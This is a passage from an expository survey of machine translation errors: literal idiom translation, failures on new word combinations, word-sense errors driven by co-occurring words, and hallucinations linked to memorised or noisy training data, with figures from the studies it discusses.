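How much unprompted variation matters depends largely on what the translation is for. It does no damage in a news story, but using two terms for one thing in a contract can cause a dispute. Under the definition used here, a context-sensitive failure requires an error, so a correct rephrasing counts as volatility but not as failure. It still shows that an irrelevant word can change the model's choice of wording, and whether that does harm depends on how good the alternative is. This would also explain why inconsistencies were less often errors in the models with more data, since a better model's second choice is more likely to be acceptable.

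### Idioms, where models use too little context

The same English–Dutch models made the opposite mistake with idioms, sometimes translating them literally. Dankers and colleagues chose 20 English idioms that occurred at least 200 times in the training data and were mostly translated non-literally there. They detected literal translations by keyword. For example, "by heart" should become "uit het hoofd" (from the head), so they counted a translation containing "hart" (heart) as literal.

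They checked the models at ten points during training and saw three phases:

1. The output consisted of very common Dutch words and had little to do with the idiom.
2. The models translated the idiom word for word. At its worst, the model with the most data did this to "out of the blue" in 95% of natural sentences, though to "come to terms with" in only 11%.
3. The models gradually memorised the correct translation.

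Children make a similar mistake when they say "goed" for "went", applying a general rule they have learned to an exception. Models trained on less data still produced more literal translations at the end of training.

When the researchers put ten random words around each idiom the models had memorised, the models went back to translating nearly all of them literally. For example, "out of the blue" became "uit het blauwe". The correct translation therefore depended on a suitable context. Making these models ignore context to fix their volatility would probably make them worse at translating idioms.

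Those 20 idioms were common ones. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) tested 1,482 idioms with existing models that translate English into seven European languages. When the idiom had its figurative meaning, the models translated it word for word in 76% to 82% of cases, depending on the language. When the meaning was literal, as in "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over", they did so in 91% to 95%. The models treated the two meanings differently, but not nearly enough. The first range overstates the errors somewhat, because a few idioms can be correctly translated word for word, such as "hand in hand", which is "Hand in Hand" in German.

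When a model paraphrased an idiom instead of translating it literally, the encoder's attention linked the idiom's words more strongly to each other and less to the rest of the sentence, as if the idiom were a single word. To test whether this mattered, the researchers erased from the model's vectors the information that a simple classifier could use to tell paraphrases from literal translations. Between 27% and 40% of the paraphrases then became literal. For example, the Danish translation of "absent across the board" changed from "over hele linjen" (all along the line) to "på tværs af bestyrelsen", which refers to a board of directors. However, erasing information about word frequency instead had almost as large an effect (27% to 34%). The experiment therefore shows that idiomatic translations are easy to disrupt, but it is weaker evidence that the erased information was specifically about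 idioms.

Language models handle idioms better, partly because they have seen far more text, but they still make many mistakes. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems from 2024 or earlier. Chinese idioms often come from ancient literature, and one that literally reads "tomorrow's yellow flower" means something out of date. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. Each system translated only 100 texts, so the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower, and the researchers deliberately included rare idioms. GPT-4 translated more than 80% of idioms well in news, but only about half in general web text.

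Progress on this is hard to measure because many automatic metrics rate the wrong translation higher. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) wrote literal and idiomatic translations of English sentences in nine languages. The literal Spanish version of "That name doesn't ring a bell", for example, means that the name doesn't touch an actual bell. The researchers gave both versions to 11 scoring models and 10 language models acting as judges. Only three of the 21 (two versions of Google's MetricX-24 and the language model Gemma 4 31B) consistently rated the idiomatic translations higher. This bias could also affect training, because using such a score as a reward would push a model towards literal translation.

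### New combinations of familiar words

A model has to memorise idioms, but it should be able to translate most new phrases from their parts. Models sometimes fail to do this. In January 2021, a popular web translator correctly translated "James breaks his promise" into Chinese but mistranslated "Taylor breaks his promise" to mean that Taylor keeps his promise. *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports this example and introduces CoGnition, a benchmark for studying the problem under controlled conditions.

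Li and colleagues tried to remove every other source of difficulty. They took simple English sentences from a collection of short everyday stories and kept only those containing no words outside the 2,000 most frequent. They machine-translated these sentences into Chinese, had professional translators correct the results, and trained a Transformer on 196,246 of the pairs. For the test, they combined familiar words into 2,160 phrases, such as "the dirty car he liked", nearly all of them absent from the training data. They placed each phrase in five different sentences adapted from the training data, and translators judged whether the model translated the phrase correctly, ignoring mistakes elsewhere.

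The model mistranslated the phrase in 27.31% of sentences, and it mistranslated 61.62% of the phrases in at least one of their five contexts. Comparing the two figures shows how much the context matters. If the phrase alone determined the outcome, each phrase would fail in all five contexts or in none, and the second figure would also be 27%. If failures were independent and equally likely in every context, it would be about 80%. The actual figure is closer to 80%. Some phrases are harder than others, but the model could often translate a phrase in one sentence and not in another.

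Errors also became more common as the task grew more complex:

- The shortest phrases, an article or similar word plus a noun, had an error rate of 4.50%. With three parts, as in "the smart lawyer", it was 13.72%, and for the longest phrases 36.63%.
- Adding a modifier such as "he liked" raised the error rate by about 20 percentage points, while adding an adjective raised it by less than three. Chinese puts "he liked" before "the dog", so the model has to reorder the words.
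- The error rate rose steadily with the number of words around the phrase. It also rose with the average distance between grammatically linked words in the surrounding sentence, a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process.

The model's error rate depended much more on how often the whole phrase occurred in the training data than on how often its individual words did, which made little difference. The model made no errors on the few phrases that occurred more than ten times. Its error rate was 5% on phrases that occurred between one and ten times and 27.53% on new ones.

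CoGnition is artificial in ways that may inflate these numbers. Its training set is tiny by current standards, and some test sentences are very odd, like one about a person who became sick from eating all of the peanut butter "on the ball". The model's translation put the peanut butter on a sports field, which is wrong but arguably more sensible. Later researchers used the benchmark mainly to compare modified versions of the Transformer, as in *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021) and *Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (2023), so we can learn little from its results about language models trained on trillions of words. Far fewer everyday phrases are new to those models, but the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with length, so no corpus can contain all the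 long ones.

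## Nearby words that push a model to the wrong sense

New phrases can mislead a model, and so can a very familiar phrase used with an unfamiliar meaning. In 2020, Google Translate turned "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" into "John traf seine Frau in der heißen Quelle von 1988". "Quelle" means a spring of water, not the season. The correct word is "Frühling", which Google Translate chose when the sentence didn't contain "hot".

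In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) suspected that "hot" had appeared with "Quelle" so often in the training data that it outweighed the year. They had no access to Google's data, so they trained their own English–German models, counted how often words occurred together in the corpus, and checked whether the counts predicted the errors.

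### Measuring the pull of a context

They studied nouns with several unrelated meanings, such as "spring", "bat" and "letter", and grouped the German translations of each noun by sense. For "spring", one group contains "Frühling" and "Frühjahr", another "Quelle" and "Brunnen", and a third "Feder", the metal coil. Software then matched each English noun in the corpus with its German translation, which shows the sense used in that sentence.

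All the other English words in the sentence count as attractors of that sense. In film subtitles, frequent attractors of "spring" included "summer" and "winter" for the season, "hot" and "water" for the water source, and "like", "back" and "thing" for the coil. The last three have almost no connection to coils.

Emelin and colleagues scored the strength of an attractor in two ways. The first is simply the number of training pairs in which word $w$ occurs with sense $c$. The second is positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance:

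$$\text{PPMI}(w,c)=\max\left(\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)},\,0\right)$$

The paper prints this formula without the logarithm, but the standard definition has one, and without it the maximum would do nothing. Under either score, the disambiguation bias of a sentence $S$ towards a sense is the average over its words, with zero for any word never seen with that sense:

$$\text{DB}(S,c)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\text{DB}(w_i,c)$$

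The last step is to subtract the bias towards the right sense from the bias towards the most strongly favoured wrong sense. A positive result means that the context as a whole favours that wrong sense over the right one.

Suppose a corpus has 500 sentence pairs in which "spring" means the season and 500 in which it means a water source. These counts and the ones below are invented.

| Word in the sentence | Pairs with the season | Pairs with the water source |
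|---|---|---|
| hot | 10 | 240 |
| 1988 | 20 | 0 |
| met | 30 | 20 |
| John, his, wife, in, the, of (together) | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 960 | 1,160 |

The sentence has ten words, including "spring" itself, which scores zero. Its bias is therefore 116 towards the water source and 96 towards the season, a difference of 20 in favour of the wrong sense. Without "hot", the averages over the remaining nine words are 102.2 for the water source and 105.6 for the season, which slightly favours the season. That matches what Google did.

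Mutual information gives a different answer on the same numbers. "Hot" occurs with the water source 1.92 times as often as chance would predict, and "1988" occurs with the season twice as often. In base-2 logarithms, these are scores of 0.94 and 1. "Met" adds 0.26 for the season, and the other six words add nothing if each is evenly split. The season now scores higher, 1.26 to 0.94, even with "hot" in the sentence. Counts give more weight to common words, whereas mutual information gives a high score to any word that strongly indicates one sense, even a rare one such as a year.

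### Predicting the errors

Emelin and colleagues trained a Transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network on about 15 million pairs of subtitles, and again on 4.9 million sentence pairs, mostly from news, parliamentary text and web pages. They compared the bias of test sentences that each model translated correctly with the bias of those it mistranslated. Their correlation measure pairs every mistranslated sentence with every correctly translated one. It equals the share of pairs in which the mistranslated sentence has the higher bias, minus the share in which the correctly translated one does.

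The difference in counts had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.73 in all six models. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.7 means the mistranslated sentence had the higher bias in 85% of pairs. Sentence length had a correlation of about zero. The difference in mutual information had a slightly lower correlation than the difference in counts for every model, at 0.63 to 0.71. One possible reason is that the models themselves gave too much weight to common clues and too little to rare, decisive ones.

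The researchers also tested the models on the 3,000 sentences with the largest difference in counts and on another 3,000 picked at random. Error rates were up to 6.1 times higher on the first set. Models chose the right sense in up to 96% of the random sentences, but the Transformer, the best of the three designs, was right in only 77% to 82% of the first set.

The counts may only be measuring how rare a sense is. If the season occurred in ten times as many sentences as the coil, even "the" would have about ten times as high a count with the season, and the measure would favour the season regardless of the sentence. Translation models were already known to do badly on rare senses, so the researchers compared the 3,000 sentences with the rarest senses to the 3,000 most biased ones. The two sets overlapped by 72.63% for subtitles and 64.4% for news.

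They replied that the frequency of a sense is itself an accident of the training data, and that the remaining sentences show that the measure captures something more. The first point is fair, but it is a large concession, because a model can prefer common senses without any misleading neighbour. The second is weak, because an overlap doesn't show how many errors fell outside it. The mutual information results are a better defence, because that score divides by how common the sense is and predicted errors nearly as well. But the division doesn't entirely remove the effect of frequency, because a rare sense has fewer known attractors and every unknown word scores zero.

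### Adding one adjective

A cleaner test is to keep the sense fixed and change a neighbour. Emelin and colleagues took sentences of at least ten tokens and added an adjective, or replaced one, choosing adjectives that the corpus linked to a different sense. An edit succeeded only if the model had translated the noun correctly beforehand and afterwards switched to the sense that the adjective favoured. These examples come from their Transformers:

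| English, with the added adjective in brackets | Translation without it | Translation with it |
|---|---|---|
| opens the (large) boot, takes some flowers out | Kofferraum (car boot) | Stiefel (footwear) |
| mixed up with the newspapers and (different) letters | Briefen (mail) | Buchstaben (characters) |
| beating him with an (old) bat | Schläger (club) | Fledermaus (animal) |
| winter delivered an early dose of (natural) spring | Frühjahrsdosis (dose of springtime) | Naturquelle (water source) |

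Several precautions kept the sentences reasonable. The adjective had to appear somewhere in the corpus modifying the noun in its correct sense, a rule meant to exclude a "flying bat" in a baseball game. A German language model had to predict the right sense from the rest of the reference translation, and an English one had to score the edited sentence as nearly as natural as the original.

The researchers then tested the 10,000 edits that ranked as most dangerous based on the counts, all of them next to the ambiguous noun. Between 4.62% and 24.39% of these edits switched the model to the wrong sense, depending on the model and the corpus, and the subtitle models were more vulnerable. Picking edits this way worked up to 4.25 times as well as picking them at random. The rarity of a sense can't explain these switches by itself, because the edit didn't change the right sense and the model had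 chosen that sense before the edit.

The edits barely affected people. Two bilingual judges chose the wrong sense in 11.23% of edited sentences and in 11.45% of ordinary sentences from the high-bias sets. An error rate of 11% is high for humans, and it suggests that some sentences were unclear or had the wrong sense marked as correct. A few edits were silly, such as putting "vampire" before a bat used in sport, which the researchers blamed on wrong translations in the corpus. Problems like these make some of the models' mistakes more excusable than the boot example. The judges also rated the edited sentences a little less natural (3.94 out of 5, against 4.18), though they rarely agreed with each other on naturalness.

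The adjectives that push a model to the wrong sense depend on more than its training corpus. Emelin and colleagues trained a second Transformer on each corpus, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They measured overlap as the number of edits that caused errors in both models divided by the number that caused errors in at least one. The overlap was 25.2% for subtitles and 12.4% for news. If the two models were equally susceptible, only about 40% of the edits that worked on one subtitle model also worked on the other, and about 22% for news. Models of different designs overlapped even less, at 10.1% to 18.2% for subtitles and 5.7% to 9.1% for news.

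Corpus statistics therefore predict which sentences are at risk much better than they predict which ones a given model will get wrong. Many of the choices between senses must be close enough for the model's initial weights to determine the outcome.

### Is relying on co-occurrence a fault?

A neighbouring word can be good evidence of which sense is meant, although Emelin and colleagues call the correlations behind these errors superficial and say that models rely on them too much. In the sentence about bananas and dates, a translator knows which sense to use from a neighbouring word. In the invented corpus, 240 of the 250 sentences that contain both "hot" and "spring" are about water, so a model that used only "hot" to choose the sense of "spring" would be right in 96% of them.

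Relying on "hot" greatly reduces the training loss. Across those 250 sentences, a model that gave each sense a probability of one half would have a total loss of 173 from choosing between the two senses. Giving the water source 96% whenever it saw "hot" would reduce that loss to 42. Learning to recognise the exceptions could then remove at most the remaining 42.

The ten sentences about a hot season account for about 32 of the remaining loss of 42, at 3.2 each, so handling them correctly would lower the loss. But learning "hot" reduces the loss about three times as much as learning everything else that matters in these sentences, and the model has far more examples to learn it from. The model could reduce the remaining loss either by learning that a year after "spring of" points to the season or by memorising the ten sentences. The training loss could be equally low either way, but only learning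 the pattern would help with the sentence about John and his wife.

It seems fair to blame the model for how it weighs the evidence, but not for using co-occurrence at all. A competent translator also associates "hot spring" with water, but drops that reading on reaching "of 1988". The clearest errors in the study are those where the adjective has almost no bearing on the sense. "Large boot" can refer to part of a car or to footwear, and the German for "old bat" should depend on whether the sentence describes someone using it to hit people.

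### Word senses in newer systems

Later tests look mostly at how well systems handle rare senses. For *DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked 667 English sentences and listed good and bad translations of one ambiguous word in each, for eight target languages. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", for example, German "Gläschen" (little glass) is good and "Injektion" is bad. Of the 22 systems tested, a small multilingual model did worst, choosing the right sense 20% of the time. GPT-4 did best with 71%, ahead of the commercial translators DeepL (66%) and Google (57%).

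The test is deliberately difficult. Only about 11% of its sentences use the tested word in its most frequent sense, and more than a quarter use the ninth most frequent sense or a rarer one. The accuracy figures also leave out translations that match neither list, which make up a quarter of GPT-4's translations and over 60% of one small model's. GPT-4's translations date from November 2023.

On average, accuracy was 35 percentage points lower on the rarest group of senses than on the most frequent sense, and the drop was similar for strong and weak systems. When a system chose a wrong sense, that sense was more common than the right one 76% of the time. The test words have 10.6 senses on average, and the right one ranks about fifth in frequency. By a rough calculation from those averages, a wrong sense chosen at random would be more common than the right one a little under half the time. So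 the systems do prefer common senses, and the move to language models didn't eliminate this preference. However, Martelli and colleagues didn't vary the surrounding words, so their results support the Emelin study's findings on rare senses but don't test the effect of attractors.

Newer models are much better at telling senses apart when asked directly. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested models by marking one word in a sentence and having them pick its meaning from a dictionary list. The best model scored 95.6%. Many of the remaining mistakes involve very fine distinctions. For example, two of three leading models took "however" to mean "despite that" in a sentence where lexicographers chose "by contrast". The three lexicographers who reviewed the most doubtful items often disagreed.

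Choosing a sense from a list is easier than translating, because the model is given the word in question and its possible senses. A high average can also hide a weakness. The models of 2020 scored up to 96% on random sentences but far less on sentences with misleading nearby words, and Philippov and colleagues didn't select for such sentences. A model that scores 95.6% on ordinary text would very probably handle "the hot spring of 1988" well, but the average doesn't establish that.

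Instruction tuning may strengthen a model's preference for one reading. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models translated ambiguous Chinese sentences before and after instruction tuning. The pretrained models produced more varied translations, while most of the tuned ones strongly favoured a single interpretation, often a common one. Choosing one reading of an ambiguous sentence isn't an error, since a translator usually has to, but the tuned models' outputs show less about how ambiguous the sentence is.

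### One decisive detail against a familiar pattern

The year in the hot spring sentence is a small detail that should override a strong association. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for the same conflict outside translation. One of their examples is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

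Their larger test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either scientist, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society could be Albert Einstein or Edward Witten, but one who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics must be Witten.

| Model | Errors with little or no reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
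|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% |

Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage, and newer models have since replaced all four. Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. The researchers also asked about each fact separately, for instance whether Einstein had received the prize. In 61% of the cases where Claude chose the wrong scientist with little reasoning, it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, error rates fell to 3.4% or less for every model. The models could evidently compare facts given in the prompt, but were worse at recalling the right fact when they needed it.

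Hu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. Write $y_s$ for the answer that a familiar association suggests, $y_*$ for the correct answer, $z$ for the prompt, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_*$ for how frequent the two associations were in the training data. Under their assumptions,

$$\frac{P(y_s\mid z)}{P(y_*\mid z)}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*}\cdot\frac{P(y_s\mid z,s)}{P(y_*\mid z,*)}$$

where the last fraction compares how confidently each association leads to its own answer. If the familiar association is frequent enough, the wrong answer wins.

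One questionable assumption is that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, which amounts to assuming that the decisive detail has no effect. The paper's more general version is easier to accept. It allows the detail to shift the odds, but only by a limited factor, so a large enough imbalance in the training data still outweighs it. Experiments would be needed to show whether real models have such a limit.

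The frequency explanation has only mixed support. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, though models that simply favoured whoever appears most in their training text should make more. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The researchers suggest that specific links, such as the one between a person and an award, mislead the models, rather than fame. That may be right, but they couldn't inspect the training data to count such links, whereas Emelin and colleagues had been able to do so for "hot" and "spring".

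In a smaller test of 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. A few of the test's answers are debatable. For example, one question asks how to tell a lighting operator about a spare cable during a live show, and tapping the operator on the shoulder instead of using the headset is scored as wrong.

Models can also give too much weight to a local detail. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues told nine models that a familiar Chinese noun had a new meaning, for example that the word for "programmer" meant "apple", and then asked for an English translation of a sentence containing it. The models used the new meaning in 75% of translations. The rate was 86% when the sentence suited the new meaning and 64% when it suited the old one, so the neighbouring words still mattered. They used the new meaning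 slightly less often for the most common nouns (71%) than for the least common (79%), as expected if more training examples make an association stronger.

Even when the prompt told the models to ignore any newly created rule, they used the new meaning in 60% of translations. Softening "means" to "may mean" had a more sensible effect, cutting use of the new meaning to 57% overall and by much more in sentences that suited the old meaning. Letting the models reason first gave inconsistent results. GPT-5.5 became better at ignoring the rule when told to, while two Qwen models adopted the new meaning almost every time.

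## Memorised training examples and output unrelated to the input

Most of the errors described so far have a visible cause. "Easier" is related to another sense of "erleichtern", and a "Quelle" is a kind of spring. Other translations are unrelated to the source. For *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) gave a German–English model a sentence meaning that only intensive checks can detect something, and the output began "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

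Translation researchers call output unrelated to the input a hallucination. The errors with "hot" and "spring" came from very frequent patterns in the training data, but one explanation of hallucination involves rare examples. According to this explanation, a model must memorise rare examples to perform well, and it breaks down most easily on the examples it has memorised. If both claims are true, a model may be unable to perform well without sometimes breaking down.

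### Types of hallucination

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described translations "completely untethered from the source material" and a simple way to find them. The researchers inserted a token into a sentence that the model translated acceptably and checked whether the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. Later papers call such a change a hallucination under perturbation. The Chinese output about UN peacekeeping, which appeared after a single letter was deleted, was an example.

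A natural hallucination occurs on an unaltered source sentence. It is detached if the output is fluent but unrelated to the source, like the sentence about blood. It is oscillatory if the output repeats itself. One model turned a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas into "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", and then kept returning to "has been".

An ordinary mistranslation may be just as harmful, but it keeps some connection to the source. "It's a demanding child" gets the workload wrong but "demanding" right. The boundary between mistranslation and hallucination is unclear. Agarwal and colleagues also counted outputs that were too short or that copied the source as hallucinations, while Raunak and colleagues excluded both, so hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare.

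### Why a good learner memorises rare examples

The theoretical half of the explanation comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which is about classification, such as labelling pictures. A learner has memorised a training example if it gets the example right only because that example was in the training set. For a training set $S$ and example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the degree of memorisation is

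$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained on } S]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i]$$

where $h$ is the trained model. An easy example scores near zero, because the model would have got it right anyway.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many sub-populations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, each seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few sub-populations are common and many are rare, so some occur only once in the training set. The learner can't work out the right label for these from its other examples, so it either memorises the single example or guesses.

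Whether memorising an example helps depends on how often its sub-population will turn up again. Suppose half of all cases come from 500 uncommon sub-populations and the other half from 500,000 very rare ones. Each sub-population has one of two labels, chosen at random, and the learner sees 1,000 examples.

| | Uncommon kinds | Very rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Chance that a new case is of one particular kind | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
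| Kinds that occur exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
| Share of new cases that belong to those kinds | 18.4% | 0.05% |

Memorising the 500 examples in the last column is almost useless, while memorising the other 184 helps with nearly a fifth of all future cases. But the learner has seen each of these 684 kinds exactly once and can't tell which ones will be useful, so its best policy is to memorise them all. Its expected error is then about 34%, nearly all of it on kinds it has never seen, compared with about 43% if it guesses on the 684.

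Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong}]$$

$\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that has occurred exactly once. In the example it is about 0.00027, and a guessing learner gets 342 of the 684 wrong. Multiplying the two gives the nine-point difference. Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and with ten equally common labels, failing to fit them adds about seven percentage points of error.

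The argument holds only if the data contain many kinds of example that each have a frequency of roughly 1/n, where n is the size of the training set. If every kind is much more common or much rarer than that, failing to memorise the examples seen only once barely reduces accuracy. The labels must also be mostly right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising can make a model worse when the data contain many errors, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

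In translation, the exact same sentence rarely comes up again, so a memorised answer helps only if the model also gives it for similar inputs. Feldman calls this coupling and multiplies the error added by not memorising by the coupling's strength, so memorising brings no benefit when there is no coupling.

### Adding a common word to memorised sentences

Raunak and colleagues applied the idea to translation and hypothesised that memorised sentences are the most likely to produce hallucinations when slightly changed. They assumed that Feldman's theory holds for translation and did not test it, as *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) points out. Their experiment therefore tests only whether memorised examples are fragile.

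Removing one example at a time and retraining would have taken 160,000 training runs, one for each German–English sentence pair in their corpus. Instead, they trained ten Transformers on random subsets of about 101,000 pairs. A pair's memorisation value was the average translation quality on that pair of the models that had trained on it, minus the average for the models that had not. They calculated these values separately with three quality measures: BLEU, exact match with the reference, and chrF, which counts overlapping runs of characters between output and reference.

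For each measure, they then took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random pairs from the rest. They put each of 30 very common words at the start of each source sentence, one at a time. They counted a hallucination if the original translation had at least a modest overlap with the reference and the new translation had almost no overlap with the original translation.

| Quality measure used to estimate memorisation | Memorised sentences that hallucinated, out of 100 | Random sentences that hallucinated, out of 100 |
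|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 | 4 |

The first two gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the last could easily be. Which examples count as "memorised" also depends on the measure. Exact match is crude because it scores a translation with one different word the same as gibberish. Even with chrF, most insertions did not cause hallucinations. The 51 sentences account for 431 hallucinations in 3,000 attempts, or about 14%.

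The memorised sentences also had unusual attention patterns. The entropy of the attention weights is low when a few words receive most of the weight. In the last decoder layer, it averaged 1.85 for memorised sentences and 2.70 for random ones. The last source token received 35% of the attention in memorised sentences, compared with 25% in random ones. Earlier researchers had seen similar patterns in hallucinated translations, so the model may already have been close to hallucinating on the memorised sentences. But entropy also tends to be lower in short sentences, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length.

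A bigger problem is that the most memorised sentences are strange. One is "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", another is a string of powers of two, and a third alternates between "move" and "no". A model may handle such strings badly whether or not it has memorised them. The result is a correlation from one small design with 42 million parameters, trained on a corpus that was very small even for 2021.

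Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, provide some evidence that the strangeness of a sentence doesn't fully explain hallucinations. They estimated memorisation for a million sentence pairs in each of five language pairs, training 40 models per language pair on random halves of the data. In their English–Dutch tests, hallucinations came disproportionately from highly memorised sentences, but only in models that had trained on those sentences. Strangeness alone should have affected the other models too, though the researchers also chose the two groups' training data differently.

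In the same study, the researchers removed different groups of examples from the training data. Removing the highly memorised ones generally did the most damage, lowering BLEU and making the models more prone to hallucinate overall. Although the models were vulnerable on memorised sentences, training on those sentences made the models more robust elsewhere, so deleting them to prevent hallucination would probably backfire.

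### Bad training pairs and the hallucinations they cause

Raunak and colleagues thought natural hallucinations had a separate cause, training pairs whose two sides don't match. To test this experimentally, they added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 good ones in four arrangements, trained a model on each arrangement, and ran every model on the same 21 German sentences.

| Mismatched pairs added | What the model did with the 21 German sentences |
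|---|---|
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated translation | Hallucinated on 7, with no repetitive output |
| 21 translations, each attached to 1,000 unrelated sources | Hallucinated on 9, including 8 exact copies of a training translation |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | Produced repetitive output for 16 |
| 21 sources, each with one wrong translation repeated 1,000 times | Reproduced the wrong translation every time |
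| None | No hallucinations |

In the first two arrangements, the 21 test sentences were not in the training data, so the damage also affected sentences the models had not seen. The second arrangement's model translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's remark about an unprecedented victory. The pattern was similar but weaker from English to German, where the second arrangement's model hallucinated on only two sentences.

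The training loss may explain why the third arrangement leads to repetition. If one source has 1,000 unrelated translations, the model lowers its loss most by assigning probability to words and phrases according to how common they are across all the translations. Decoding then strings together the most common ones. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits outputs such as the one about the US and the past two decades.

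BLEU scores on the ordinary test set barely changed. The clean model scored 33.65 and the four corrupted ones scored between 33.26 and 34.03, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would not have noticed a problem. The noise was extreme, however, making up about 12% of the data, with up to 1,000 repeats.

Isolated mismatches seem less harmful. Dankers and colleagues found that models mostly failed to learn pairs whose source and target were wholly unrelated, even after 100 passes through the data. The models more readily memorised translations that were nearly correct, such as a Dutch translation of "Is this a hunting game?" that leaves out "hunting".

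Hallucinations can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a small, fast "student" model on the translations of a larger "teacher". *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared such students with models of the same size trained on the original data, which contained 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. On average the students produced 31% more oscillatory hallucinations, although the increase varied a lot and Polish–English showed none.

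The students were also more prone to what *Finding Memo* (2022) calls extractive memorisation, where a model produces the full memorised translation when given no more than three quarters of the source. One student translated the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team" as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", although the researchers had cut off the words about football. Extractive memorisation is the opposite of volatility, because the output stays the same when it should change.

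### Large multilingual models and low-resource languages

In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) repeated the perturbation test on much larger systems. They tested the M2M models, trained on 7.5 billion sentences in 100 languages, a small student model called SMaLL100, and the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They misspelled words, changed capitalisation or put common tokens at the start of English sentences. For high-resource languages, which have plenty of training data, four of the five models never hallucinated and SMaLL100 did so in 0.017% of cases. For low-resource languages, the average rate was between 0.06% and 0.30%.

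These rates are reassuring about ordinary sentences, but they don't refute the earlier result about memorised ones. Guerreiro and colleagues chose test sentences that the M2M models had not trained on, and kept only the fifth that the models translated best. The fair comparison is with the random group in the 2021 study, where one sentence in 100 led to a hallucination.

Natural hallucinations were much more common and occurred almost entirely with low-resource languages. The table gives average rates for translation to and from English.

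| Model (parameters) | Low-resource | Medium-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M (418 million) | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M (1.2 billion) | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M (12 billion) | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 (330 million) | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A few very bad language pairs raise the average hallucination rates for low-resource pairs. For the largest model, the median rate was 2.2%. Size helped less than one might expect, and SMaLL100 hallucinated far less than a model 36 times as big. It had trained on equal amounts of data for every language pair and had a smaller decoder, which may have made it rely more on the source. Models that hallucinated less didn't necessarily translate better.

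Some of these outputs resemble those in the second row of the noise experiment. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the models produced the same toxic text for several unrelated sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for this text among the reference translations in the web data used to build the training set, so the cause was probably bad data rather than the memorising of rare but correct examples.

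When ChatGPT failed, it instead wrote in the wrong language, added material, or declined to translate, and a second attempt usually fixed the problem. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reports that language models used for commercial translation now often add a few plausible words instead of babbling. In one case, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's programme, although the source named no country. That error is more like the familiar associations described in the previous section than a memorised sentence, and readers are much less likely to notice it than a remark about blood and history.

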